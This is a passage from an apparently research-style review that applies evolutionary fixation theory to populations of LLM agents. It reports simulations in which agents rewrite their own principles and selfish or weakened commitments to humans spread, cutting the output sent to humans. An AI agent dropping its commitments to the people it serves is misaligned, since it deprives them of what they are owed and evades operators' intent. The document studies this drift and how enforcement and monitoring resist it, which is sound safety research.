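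How much the theorem covers depends on the game. Ferreira and Neves applied it to a generous type in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which always returns cooperation and forgives a third of defections. The other types were constant defectors and a slightly unreliable version of tit-for-tat. With their payoffs, the proof covers only populations in which the generous type makes up about 88% or more. They extended the result to shares above about 33% by finding the worst mixes numerically for 200 players, but they couldn't prove that these were the worst mixes in general.

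Ferreira and Neves also looked at the opposite situation, in which a type is the least fit when it makes up almost the whole population. Under the replicator equation, the population then moves away from that state, but the type's takeover probability doesn't necessarily approach zero. It can even approach 1 if the type does badly when common but very well when rare. The population usually falls back many times before a lucky run completes the takeover. Ferreira and Neves did prove that the chance that the type takes over without its share first falling below some threshold approaches zero.

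A variant that performs poorly when common can therefore still take over eventually, although this may take extremely long. If the variant is the least fit type in every mix where its share is below some threshold, its takeover probability from any starting share below that threshold approaches zero as the population grows. Selfish agents don't meet this condition, because they do better than unconditional sharers whenever enforcers make up less than a share s of the population.

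### An approximation for weak selection

If payoffs have only a small effect on copying, the takeover probability has a much simpler approximation. Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, start from the neutral takeover probability, which is the type's share x of the population, and calculate a small correction for selection.

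Treating the shares as continuous turns the averages over neighbouring points into a differential equation. If fitness is a polynomial in the shares, as it is with a payoff table, the correction is a polynomial too. Only its coefficients remain to be found, and their number doesn't depend on the population size. For a payoff table with three types there are at most nine coefficients, compared with 4,851 unknowns in the exact system for 100 agents. For four types there are at most 27, compared with 156,849.

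The result is especially simple when fitness is constant. Let a type's fitness be 1 + σ, where σ is its selective advantage, and let σ̄ be the average of σ over the whole starting population. For any number of types, the takeover probability is approximately

$$x + \frac{Nx}{2}\,(\sigma - \bar\sigma)$$

Selection therefore favours a type exactly when its fitness is above the population average. A variant with no advantage over most residents can still have a better than neutral chance of taking over if a few residents are less fit than the rest.

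For a single variant with σ = 0.002 among 99 residents with σ = 0, x is 0.01 and σ̄ is 0.00002. The approximation gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.00198 = 0.01099. The exact formula for two types gives 0.01102. With stronger selection the two soon diverge:

| Advantage σ | Approximation, N = 100 | Exact, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.95% | 9.09% |
| 0.01 | 1.50% | 1.57% |
| 0.002 | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| −0.01 | 0.51% | 0.58% |
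| −0.02 | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| −0.1 | −3.95% | 0.0003% |

The approximation is meant for advantages no larger than about 1/N, which is 0.01 here. A 10% handicap is ten times that size, so the approximation gives a negative probability.

Braga and colleagues checked the formula against simulations with four types and 100 individuals, using 100,000 runs for each setting. The results agreed extremely well, even somewhat beyond σ = 0.01. However, each type started with a quarter of the population, which is an easier test than starting with a single copy of the variant. With two types and σ = 0.02, the approximation is about 3% too low for a variant that starts with a quarter of the population and about 13% too low for one that starts as a single copy.

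The method can also handle variants that help each other. Braga and colleagues consider two types that raise each other's fitness and compete with a third type whose fitness is constant. The mutual help raises a type's chance of taking over if it starts with less than half the population, but lowers that chance if it starts with more than half, because its partner is then its main rival. The effect is small under weak selection. If two such variants each make up 10% of a population of 100 and the strength of the mutual help is 0.01, the help raises each one's chance of taking over by about 0.13 percentage points.

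Applied to the sharing game, the method gives a simple rule for large populations. Weak selection favours a single selfish agent if the enforcers' share of the population is below

$$\frac{3s}{1+s}$$

When all the residents are enforcers, this reduces to the condition s > 0.5 from the one-third law. For s = 0.25, the threshold is 60% enforcers, but a rare selfish agent earns more than the residents only if enforcers make up less than 25% of the population. Between 25% and 60%, it is at a disadvantage when it first appears but is still more likely to take over than a neutral variant.

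As with two types, the effect is small when w is small. With 100 agents, s = 0.25 and w = 0.01, the selfish agent's chance of taking over is about 1.12% if there are no enforcers, 1.02% if half the agents are enforcers and 0.92% if all the residents are enforcers.

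## Repeated mutation and the waiting time for a takeover

A fixation probability is the chance that a single variant takes over the population. But agents keep acquiring edited instructions and new notes, so an operator faces a series of variants, and even a very unlikely takeover will happen if the series is long enough. The operator needs to know how many variants appear before a misaligned one takes over, and what fraction of the time the population is misaligned in the long run. These two quantities can suggest very different levels of risk.

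### Jumping from one type to another

The calculation is simplest in the rare-mutation limit, where each new variant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population then consists of a single type almost all the time and occasionally switches to another. The chance of a switch from all B to all A is the chance that an A variant appears multiplied by the chance that it takes over.

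Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that as the mutation rate approaches zero, the fraction of time the population spends as each single type approaches the value calculated from these jumps alone. Mixtures of three or more types can be ignored because the population spends far less time in them than in mixtures of two. For six types and 100 agents, the calculation then needs 30 two-type fixation probabilities instead of covering more than 96 million possible populations. The assumption of rare mutation is popular because it saves so much computation, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies of repeated games that rely on it.

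With two types, the long-run shares follow from a balance. The population can't leave type A more often than it returns to it (give or take one jump), so jumps in the two directions must be equally frequent. If A and B variants are equally likely to appear, this means that

$$(\text{share of } A)\times\rho_{B\text{ among }A} = (\text{share of } B)\times\rho_{A\text{ among }B}$$

Since the shares add up to 1,

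$$\text{share of } A = \frac{\rho_{A\text{ among }B}}{\rho_{A\text{ among }B}+\rho_{B\text{ among }A}}$$

In the populations of 12 agents with measured payoffs, a cooperative Claude agent among aggressive ones was 2.53 times as likely to take over as an aggressive one among cooperative ones, so the Claude population would be aggressive 28% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Mini the ratio was 555, and the population would be aggressive 0.2% of the time. The Claude population would alternate between long periods in which all 12 agents are aggressive and longer periods in which none are, rather than usually having three or four aggressive agents.

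The waiting time depends on the same probabilities. If each aggressive variant has a 5.3% chance of taking over, then on average the 19th is the first to succeed. For GPT, it is about the 2,300th. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) splits the total time into the wait for a successful variant and the time that variant needs to spread. When mutation is rare, the wait makes up nearly all of the total.

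### Why enforcers lose in the long run

In the sharing game, the ratio of an enforcer's fitness to a selfish agent's is (1 − s)(N − i)/i when there are i selfish agents. The long-run shares depend on the product of these ratios over all counts from 1 to N − 1. The factors (N − i)/i cancel, because refusing to trade hurts whichever type is rarer, and it does so symmetrically. What remains is one factor of 1 − s for each count. This gives Chassang's Proposition 3:

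$$\text{long-run share of enforcers} = \frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}$$

The share of time that enforcers hold the population tends to zero as the population grows, whatever s is. At s = 0.5, it is 0.2% for ten agents and about 10⁻³⁰ for 100. Even if enforcers gave only 1% of their product to humans (s = 0.01), they would hold a population of 100 for 27% of the time and a population of 1,000 for about 0.004% of the time.

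This happens even though enforcers repel any small invasion. Under the replicator equation with s = 0.5, selfish agents die out whenever they make up less than a third of the population, but enforcers must exceed two thirds to take over a selfish population. Both takeovers are extremely unlikely in a large population, and the long-run share depends only on which is more likely.

*The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (2025) reports the same effect for variants whose offspring replace residents more often than random replacement would. When these variants reproduce more slowly than residents, the chance that they take over and the chance that they are eliminated once established both shrink exponentially with N, but at different rates. In populations of more than six, some of these variants prevail in the long run despite reproducing less than half as fast as residents.

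At N = 100 and s = 0.5, a selfish variant takes over from enforcers with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ selfish variants on average before one succeeds. If one appeared every second, that would be more than eight billion years. So 100 enforcers who recognise selfish agents 99% of the time and face no other variants would be safe for any period that an operator could care about, even though their long-run share is practically zero. Chassang suggests that this kind of analysis may describe the medium run better than the replicator equation does, but in this case it clearly doesn't.

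The result matters more when groups are small or enforcers often miss selfish agents. With ten agents, it takes an average of only 38 selfish variants to produce a takeover, and then almost 20,000 enforcer variants to reverse it. With 100 agents whose enforcers miss three selfish agents in ten, it takes about 1,800 selfish variants to produce a takeover.

### The route through unconditional sharers

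Enforcers can lose much faster in two steps. First, a variant that stops refusing trades, and so shares unconditionally, takes over with the neutral probability 1/N as long as there are no selfish agents. A selfish variant that appears afterwards then has about a 50% chance of taking over.

To see how much difference this makes, let new variants split evenly between the two types that the population doesn't currently consist of. Let T_E be the expected number of new variants before the selfish type takes over, starting from all enforcers, and T_U the same number starting from all unconditional sharers. Each new variant adds one to the count and may cause a jump, so

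$$\left(\frac{1}{2N}+\frac{\rho_{S\text{ among }E}}{2}\right)T_E = 1+\frac{T_U}{2N}$$

$$\left(\frac{1}{2N}+\frac{\rho_{S\text{ among }U}}{2}\right)T_U = 1+\frac{T_E}{2N}$$

With ten agents and s = 0.5, T_E = 21. If unconditional sharers never took over, it would be 77, because half of the variants would be selfish and each of these would have a 2.6% chance of taking over. With 100 agents, T_E is 208, compared with 5 × 10¹⁷ if unconditional sharers never took over. On average, 200 of these 208 variants are needed before unconditional sharers first replace the enforcers. The other eight appear after that, including any that appear when the population occasionally returns to enforcers.

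Adding unconditional sharers hardly changes the long-run shares. For ten agents, the selfish type's share is 99.8% without unconditional sharers and 99.6% with them. For 100 agents, it is almost exactly 100% either way. The long-run shares therefore don't show that adding unconditional sharers shortens the wait for the first takeover from an extremely long time to 208 variants.

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this kind of indirect invasion. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) find the same route in a game where players can contribute to a common pot, punish those who don't, or stay out. Cooperators who don't punish replace punishers by neutral drift, and defectors then invade the cooperators. Players who stay out can displace the defectors and give cooperation another chance, but the sharing game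 has no players of this type.

The drift from enforcers to unconditional sharers is also hard to notice. When there are no selfish agents, both types send the same amount to humans and accept every trade, so logs of ordinary work would look the same before and after. An operator could detect the change by occasionally adding a selfish test agent and counting how many residents refuse to trade with it.

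A second rule could help protect enforcement by having agents also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't enforce the first. This blocks unconditional sharers, but it creates a new neutral variant that enforces the first rule and not the second. With 100 agents and new variants split evenly among the other three types, the second rule raises the expected number of variants before a selfish takeover from 208 to about 920, which is still far below 5 × 10¹⁷. Any further rule of this kind would also create a neutral variant that doesn't enforce it.

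### Norm enforcers

Chassang's solution is a rule that refers to itself. A norm enforcer shares with humans and trades only with agents whose principles are at least as strict as its own, including this restriction on trade. An agent that drops any part of the rule loses its trade with all the norm enforcers, so no first step away from the rule is neutral.

The two-type formula shows how well this works against unconditional sharers. In a population of norm enforcers and unconditional sharers, each type trades only with its own kind and both give away the same share. With i unconditional sharers, a norm enforcer's fitness is therefore (N − i)/i times theirs. The products of these ratios are the binomial coefficients of N − 1, which add up to 2^(N−1), so a single unconditional sharer takes over with probability

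$$\rho_{U} = 2^{-(N-1)}$$

This is 0.2% for ten agents, compared with 10% among ordinary enforcers. For 100 agents it is about 10⁻³⁰, compared with 1%. Selfish agents do exactly as well against norm enforcers as against ordinary enforcers. The expected number of variants before a selfish takeover rises back to 72 for ten agents and 5 × 10¹⁷ for 100.

Norm enforcement requires more information, because an agent has to know both whether its partner shares and whom its partner would refuse. It also wastes output. If half the population are norm enforcers and half are unconditional sharers, half of all meetings end without a trade, even though every agent is willing to share with humans. Proposition 3 still applies, so once selfish agents take over, norm enforcers have the same negligible chance of coming back as ordinary enforcers.

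### Pragmatic enforcers

Enforcers find it hard to return because they behave in the same way when they are rare as when they are common. A lone enforcer in a selfish population refuses nearly every trade, and it gives away half of what little it makes. Chassang therefore proposes pragmatic norm enforcers, who adjust to their own share p of the population:

| Pragmatic agents' share p | Whom they trade with | What they send to humans |
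|---|---|---|
| Below p_E | Everyone | Nothing |
| From p_E to p_low | Only one another | Nothing |
| From p_low to p_high | Only one another | A share rising from 0 to s |
| Above p_high | Only one another | The full share s |

If selfish agents are the only other type, the population is all-pragmatic at least half the time in the rare-mutation limit (Proposition 4). This holds for every population size if p_E is at least 1/2 and p_low is at least as large as both p_E and 1/(2 − s). For s = 0.5, the condition on p_low means that sharing can't begin before pragmatic agents make up two thirds of the population.

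The proof shows that pragmatic agents never earn less than selfish ones. Below p_E, both types trade with everyone and keep all their output. Above p_E, each type trades only with its own kind, and the pragmatic agents are at least as numerous as the selfish ones. Once pragmatic agents start sharing, they keep at least a fraction 1 − s of their output, and the condition on p_low ensures that there are enough of them to still earn at least as much as selfish agents. Since every fitness ratio favours pragmatic agents or is neutral, a pragmatic variant among selfish agents is at least as likely to take over as a selfish variant among pragmatic agents.

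Pragmatic agents do better than "at least half" suggests with the thresholds in Chassang's numerical example (0.5, 0.85 and 0.95). With 100 agents and s = 0.5, a lone pragmatic agent has a 1.8% chance of taking over a selfish population, almost twice the neutral benchmark. The pragmatic type drifts neutrally until it makes up half the population and has an advantage from there. A lone selfish agent's chance of taking over a pragmatic population is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. A population of ten agents would be all-pragmatic 99% of the time.

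The condition on p_low is also stricter than necessary for the long-run result. If pragmatic agents started sharing fully at one half, a population of 100 would still be pragmatic nearly all the time in the long run. But a single pragmatic agent's chance of taking over a selfish population would fall from 1.8% to about 0.016%, so recovery would take roughly a hundred times as many pragmatic variants.

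The next table compares the three kinds of enforcer when the population can also contain unconditional sharers. It gives the expected number of new variants that appear before the selfish type takes over, with s = 0.5, fitness equal to payoff, and new variants again split evenly between the other two types.

| Starting population | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers | 21 | 208 |
| Norm enforcers | 72 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
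| Pragmatic norm enforcers | 1,300 | 1 × 10²⁸ |

Unconditional sharers can't make it easier for another type to invade here, because pragmatic agents, when common, exclude them and, when rare, outcompete them. Chassang also computed the long-run shares for three types numerically, with 30 agents and 12 replacements at a time. Again, both simpler kinds of enforcer had small long-run shares as mutation became rare, and the pragmatic kind had a much larger share.

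Humans receive less in exchange for this resilience. While pragmatic agents recover from a selfish takeover, they send humans nothing until they make up 85% of the population. Until then, an operator who looked only at output could not tell them from the selfish agents they are replacing. Smaller invasions also reduce output. With 20 selfish agents among 100, ordinary enforcers would still send humans 64% of what they send when there are no selfish agents, whereas pragmatic ones would send nothing. With ten selfish agents, the figures are 81% and about 40%.

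The agents also have to know how common their own type is. If someone convinced them that they were a minority, they would stop sharing and stop refusing trades, all while following their principles correctly. For a population of 100 that already consists of reliable norm enforcers, the extra protection seems to add little, since the wait of 5 × 10¹⁷ variants for a takeover is already more than long enough. The case for pragmatic enforcement is strongest where takeovers are likely to happen anyway, as in small groups, and the agents need a way to recover.

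### How rare mutation has to be

All these figures assume that variants come one at a time. A neutral variant among 100 agents takes 518 replacements on average to die out or take over. If one copy in 10,000 is a new variant, the population is therefore mixed about 5% of the time, and the assumption is a good approximation. At a rate of one in 1,000, the population is mixed roughly a third of the time.

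The average of 518 includes the many variants that vanish almost at once. A neutral variant that does take over needs about N² replacements, or 9,900 for 100 agents. A common rule of thumb is therefore that the mutation rate per replacement should be far below 1/N². In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012) proved how low the rate must be to keep the approximation's error small. They measured the error as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate probabilities of each population state. In large populations with two types, the error is small if the mutation rate is well below 1/(N ln N), unless the types can coexist. For 100 agents that is about one in 460, before constants that depend on the payoffs and on how much error is acceptable. They proved this for a process in which agents imitate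 one another and found that it also holds for the Moran process, as long as fitness rises smoothly with payoff.

If the two types tend to coexist, mutation must be far rarer for the population to be pure most of the time. Wu and colleagues show that the mutation rate must shrink exponentially as N grows, because the time a mixture lasts grows exponentially with N. For the free-riding variant among 100 agents, one type disappears only after more than 100,000 replacements on average, so new variants would have to arise in far fewer than one in 100,000 copies. With 200 agents, the limit is about 2,000 times stricter. The operator will nearly always see a mixture with such a variant, so the long-run share of each pure population is the wrong thing to calculate.

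Wu and colleagues only "optimistically speculate" that their condition also applies to three or more types if there are no stable mixtures. The sharing game has no stable mixtures, but the route through unconditional sharers requires the stricter 1/N² rule. At one variant per 10,000 copies, another variant will typically appear while unconditional sharers are still replacing the enforcers. If it is selfish and more than half the population are already unconditional sharers, it can spread before the enforcers are gone, so the true number of variants before a takeover is probably somewhat below 208.

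At that mutation rate, 208 variants would take about two million replacements to appear, which is some 5,700 years at one replacement a day but four years at one a minute. The warning time at the end is short in either case, about 1,400 replacements by Antal and Scheuring's approximation.

Agents that rewrite their own instructions may be far from the rare-mutation limit. In Chassang's simulations with language models, 40 of 100 farms are replaced each round, and each farm has a 25% chance that one of its principles is rewritten from scratch. That is more than one rewrite for every two replacements. At this rate, several agents can turn selfish in the same round, and a group of 33 has a 46% chance of taking over from enforcers. Chassang uses Proposition 3 to help explain why norm enforcement collapsed in these simulations. The proposition explains why selfish agents take over more easily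 than enforcers do, but single variants can't have caused a collapse within 100 rounds.

### When most new variants are misaligned

So far, we have assumed that variants in each direction are equally likely. Chassang considers this optimistic for agents with written principles, because there are many more ways to weaken, qualify or forget a commitment to humans than to rediscover it. But language models learn about business ethics and charity from their training data, so they may reintroduce such a commitment on their own.

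A bias in mutation matters even if mutation is extremely rare, because the balance of jumps multiplies each variant's fixation probability by the rate at which that variant appears. If misaligned variants appear b times as often as aligned ones, the odds of finding the population misaligned are b times as high. For b = 3, the 12 Claude agents would be aggressive 54% of the time instead of 28%, although aggressive agents always earn less. The GPT agents would still be aggressive only about 0.5% of the time.

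García and Traulsen point out that a large enough mutation bias can always reverse a payoff disadvantage, as long as selection isn't infinitely strong. The bias needed depends on the population size N, because the payoff advantage is a product of N − 1 ratios and usually grows exponentially with N, while b stays the same. In an example with three types, Fudenberg and Imhof made one type a hundred times less likely to mutate into the others. Its long-run share rose from 6% to 87% in a population of 10, but only from almost zero to 0.4% in a population of 50.

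Similar effects appear when agents revise their own behaviour without copying anyone. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) finds that symmetric mutation never changes a player's most frequent behaviour, but biased mutation can make the lower-payoff behaviour the most frequent.

The outcome also depends on which variants can mutate into which others. García and Traulsen compared eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each described by three yes-or-no choices. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities when any strategy could mutate into any other. When a mutation could change only one of the three choices, that range shrank sharply, and constant defection became the most common strategy at much weaker selection. Restricting mutations to one choice at a time seems more realistic for agents whose instructions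 change one line at a time.

For pragmatic enforcers, a bias of b lowers the guaranteed long-run share from 1/2 to 1/(1 + b), which is 10% if selfish variants are nine times as common. The actual share falls much less. At that bias, ten agents with the thresholds above would still be all-pragmatic 91% of the time. For 100 agents, the bias would have to be about 10²⁶ to lower the share to 1/2.

In the extreme case, selfish agents never turn into another type. Their long-run share is then 100%, whatever the payoffs and however effective the enforcers are. Fudenberg and Imhof's result excludes this case because it assumes that mutation can eventually lead from any population to any other, but McAvoy's (2015) *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* extends the result to processes without that property.

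The waiting time is less sensitive to bias. Suppose 100 enforcers produce selfish and unconditional variants equally often, but unconditional sharers produce only selfish variants and selfish agents never change. The expected number of variants before the first selfish takeover is then 202 instead of 208. It is 106 if enforcers almost always become unconditional sharers first, as Chassang assumes in the three-type calculation, and unconditional sharers mutate equally often in both directions. A bias towards misalignment can therefore determine whether a population ever recovers, but in these examples it changes the expected number of variants before the first takeover by at most a factor of two. If the bias also makes variants more frequent overall, the takeover comes proportionally sooner.

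## Comparing the theory with simulated populations of language-model agents

The formulas so far assume that every agent belongs to one of a few fixed types, but an agent run by a language model follows written instructions, which it can misread, apply loosely or rewrite. In several recent simulations, language models make the decisions and a program copies the more successful agents. None of these simulations starts with a single misaligned agent in a population of copied agents, so they test the fixation probability only indirectly.

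### Chassang's farms

In Chassang's main simulation, OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna makes the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The farms trade, share and expand under the rules of the farming model, and they also choose between two seeds each round. Yields vary from farm to farm, so a farm benefits from recording them in its constitution, which is its only memory and can hold up to ten principles.

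After the sharing decisions, each farm has a 25% chance that the model rewrites one of its principles from scratch, based only on the farm's latest results. The model then revises every farm's whole constitution, with instructions to keep the existing content and add new observations. Finally, 40 farms close, and each new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that wins the vacancy.

All 100 farms start with the same constitution. Altruists, the unconditional sharers of the sharing game, must send humans at least 50% of their beer. Enforcers must also refuse partners who don't commit to sending at least 40%. Norm enforcers must follow both rules and refuse partners who aren't selective in the same way. Pragmatic enforcers send 50% if their partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. They apply all their trading rules only if humans received more than 40% of the beer in the previous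 round.

Chassang ran each treatment ten times. The alignment share is the percentage of all beer that went to humans, and for altruists it was only 13.9%. The other three did better (standard errors in brackets):

| | Enforcers | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment share | 21.6% (1.2) | 26.7% (1.9) | 33.0% (1.6) |
| Beer sent to humans | 3,412 (177) | 3,472 (246) | 4,334 (194) |
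| Beer produced | 15,787 (72) | 13,034 (173) | 13,162 (182) |
| Successful trades | 91.8% (0.4) | 76.3% (1.0) | 76.5% (1.0) |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, but they completed about 17% fewer trades and produced about 17% less beer, which cancelled almost the whole gain. The amounts the two groups sent to humans differed by 60 units, only a fifth of the standard error of that difference. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer than either of the other two groups, with p-values of about 5%.

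Alignment declined over time in every treatment. If all farms had kept their starting constitutions, the share would have been at least 50% throughout. In an earlier run with the model gpt-5-mini, norm enforcers stayed more aligned than simple enforcers until about round 40, but their alignment then fell more steeply and ended lower. Chassang suggests that strict enforcement may delay invaders but select for more selfish ones. Few farms in that run became purely selfish. Many late constitutions still mentioned humans, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about seeds and growth.

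### The ranking agrees, the sizes don't

The next table compares the theory with all of Chassang's simulations. The theory column gives the expected number of new variants before a selfish takeover of 100 agents, calculated as before, and the other columns give alignment shares. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also had ten runs per treatment. The two gpt-5-mini columns show single runs. They differ in whether the rewriting step picks from all ten slots in the constitution or only those in use.

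| Start | Theory | gpt-6-luna | Qwen3-8B | gpt-5-mini, all slots | gpt-5-mini, used slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 8 | 13.9% | 16.9% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| Enforcers | 208 | 21.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Norm enforcers | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 26.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% | 26.0% |
| Pragmatic enforcers | 1 × 10²⁸ | 33.0% | 34.4% | 42.1% | 39.9% |

Altruists come last and pragmatic enforcers first in all four columns, as the theory predicts. The order of the two middle treatments, norm enforcers and simple enforcers, is less certain. The gap between them is about twice its standard error with gpt-6-luna, less than one standard error with Qwen3-8B, and reversed in one of the gpt-5-mini runs. This is weak support for a theory that predicts norm enforcers will outlast simple enforcers by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

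Trade refusals may not explain the whole ranking, because the constitutions also differ in how often they mention humans. The altruist constitution mentions them in one principle, and the pragmatic one in three. If a rewrite deletes the sharing principle, the remaining mentions could lead the model to restore it at the next revision. With Qwen3-8B, farms completed between 84% and 86% of trades in all four treatments, so enforcement hardly changed how often farms refused to trade. Yet the enforcers' alignment share was about 1.5 times the altruists'. Enforcers may have directed their refusals at misaligned farms, or rewrites may have been less likely to remove concern for humans from the longer constitutions.

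The pragmatic constitution also differs slightly from the type in Chassang's Proposition 4. In the theory, pragmatic agents trade with everyone and share nothing while they are rare. In the simulation, even then, they send humans 30% and require partners to send something. A lone pragmatic farm among purely selfish ones would therefore refuse every trade, just as an ordinary enforcer would. Chassang chose these milder rules because alignment doesn't drift straight to zero in the simulations, but the proposition doesn't guarantee recovery under them.

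### Why alignment collapsed so quickly

A lone selfish farm is too unlikely to take over a population of 100 reliable enforcers for this to explain the collapse. The model rewrites about 2,500 principles in 100 rounds. Even if every rewrite produced a selfish farm, the chance that any of them would take over is about one in 100 trillion. But if enforcers missed three in ten selfish partners, 2,500 selfish variants could be enough for a takeover.

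Frequent rewriting is a more likely cause. If the model picks from all ten slots, a given principle has a 2.5% chance of being rewritten each round. At that rate, only about 8% of farms would still have the original sharing principle after 100 rounds, even if no farm had any advantage. If the model picks only from used slots, a norm enforcer's sharing principle initially has a 6.25% chance of being rewritten each round, and this chance falls as the constitution gets longer. A rewritten principle may still tell the farm to share, but the model is given only one round of results when it writes the replacement.

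Enforcement works against this loss, because selfish farms win few vacancies while they are rare. We can estimate how much rewriting it can withstand by modelling a large population of enforcers with s = 0.5 who recognise every selfish farm. Each round, we replace 40% of the farms in proportion to investment, then turn a fraction u of the enforcers selfish. At u = 2.5%, the selfish share settles at about 7%. Above u = 4.3%, selfish farms take over. At u = 6.25%, they are a majority after 16 rounds. Chassang's settings thus put the rewriting rate close to the point where enforcement fails, before counting any losses from revising the whole constitution.

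The constitutions also allow a third type of farm that the two-type theory ignores. Farms start by sending 50%, but enforcers accept anyone who commits to 40%. A farm that cuts its commitment to 40% keeps 60% of its beer instead of 50% and loses no trade, so its relative fitness is 1.2. Under the Moran rule, a single such farm would have a 17% chance of taking over. Once most farms send 40%, a farm can lower the commitment it demands from partners without losing anything, which allows the next cut. This sequence would resemble the gradual weakening that Chassang describes.

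Replacing 40 farms at once may have contributed too, because the number of selfish farms can then rise by several in one round. But it also speeds up enforcement, since refused farms' share of the population falls only when vacancies arise.

These explanations are inferences from the settings. Chassang set both rates high to make the simulations cheaper, and the published runs don't vary them. A few further runs could test the explanations:

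- Give vacancies to random farms regardless of investment. If alignment fell just as fast, rewriting alone would be enough to explain the decline.
- Cut rewriting to one farm every ten rounds and drop the general revision. If enforcement then held for 100 rounds, frequent rewriting would be the likely cause of the collapse.
- Replace one farm at a time, with rewriting cut in the same proportion. Without that cut, there would be 25 rewrites for every replacement, and enforcement would have almost no effect.
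- Switch off rewriting, replace one farm at a time and plant one selfish farm. It should take over about half the time among altruists and practically never among enforcers.

Planting one selfish farm that never takes over would be a weak test of the theory. Planting larger groups among enforcers would test it better, because the predicted chance of takeover rises steeply between 25 and 40 selfish farms. Twenty runs at each of several group sizes would show whether the invasion barrier is anywhere near one third.

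### A control without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included the kind of control that Chassang's simulations lack. Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and each new agent's prompt was an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents received neither the payment rule nor any feedback.

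One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for the amount of text they produced. In the control, two random agents disappeared each round and random agents supplied the new prompts. Each condition had ten runs:

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Runs ending with one founder's descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | not reported |
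| Charges for text | 37% | 10% | 8 of 10 |
| Control | 38% | 67% | 0 of 10 |

The control's lineages behaved much as the neutral Moran process predicts. With 20 agents, one founder's descendants take over after an average of 380 replacements, but these runs had only about 50. By then, about six of the 20 founders should still have descendants, and the observed average was 6.7. This agreement was expected because nothing an agent did affected its chance of being copied or removed.

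The market that charged for text had almost the same turnover, so chance alone can't explain why one founder's descendants took over in eight of ten runs. Selection there was stronger than under the Moran rule, because only the five most profitable agents could leave copies.

In the control, rewriting alone tended to make agents more accurate, although the change was not statistically significant. In the market that charged for text, selection therefore lowered accuracy despite any tendency of rewriting to raise it. In Chassang's farms, rewriting and selection probably both reduce sharing, so the observed decline doesn't show how much each contributes.

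The collapse in accuracy matters to an operator as much as the takeovers do. The market never rewarded wrong answers, but it charged agents for text, and agents that wrote less were also less accurate. The charge therefore favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". An operator who copies the cheapest agents could likewise spread an unwanted trait without rewarding it directly.

### Hundreds of agents in large groups

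*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger populations. Each of 512 simulated users picks a model and an attitude, either collective or selfish, and receives a strategy that the model wrote for that attitude. Users then play in groups of 4 or 64 and tend to switch to what has worked better for other users.

The February version of the study compared six models and reported that newer ones tend to produce worse outcomes for society when agents pursue individual gain. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it sounds, because one of the older models, Mistral 7b, wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt asked for. Its "exploitative" agents did little harm partly because they weren't very exploitative. The newer models were also trained to reason before answering, unlike some of the older ones. A revised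 version tests only three current models and doesn't compare them with older ones.

The clearer result in the revised version is about group size. The table shows the percentage of users with a collective attitude and the welfare achieved, from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best). These runs had 16 games per generation, and runs with four games gave similar results.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
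|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a common pot | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
| Averting a shared disaster | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

In the game with a common pot, the program doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. A player in a group of four gets back half of what it puts in, so it gains 0.5 points by keeping its contribution. In a group of 64, a player gets back only about 3%, so it gains 0.97 points by doing so.

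The selection rule looks quite different from the Moran rule, but the two are closely related. In the revised version, a user compares payoffs with another user and copies them with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

where Δ is the other user's payoff minus the user's own and β is the strength of selection. If a variant earns Δ more than a resident, the chance of losing a variant is therefore e^(−βΔ) times the chance of gaining one. This is the same ratio as in the Moran process with exponential fitness and w = β. If users switched one at a time, the two-type formula would give exactly the same takeover probabilities. With β = 1 and payoffs counted per round, a lone player who never contributes would have a 39% chance of taking over a population of constant contributors in groups of four, and a 62% chance in groups of 64.

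These populations don't settle on one type, because each choice of model or attitude changes at random with probability 0.25% per generation. Among 512 users, this produces new variants in most generations. The February version was further from the Moran process, because 448 of the 512 users copied someone at the same time and 10% of these then mutated.

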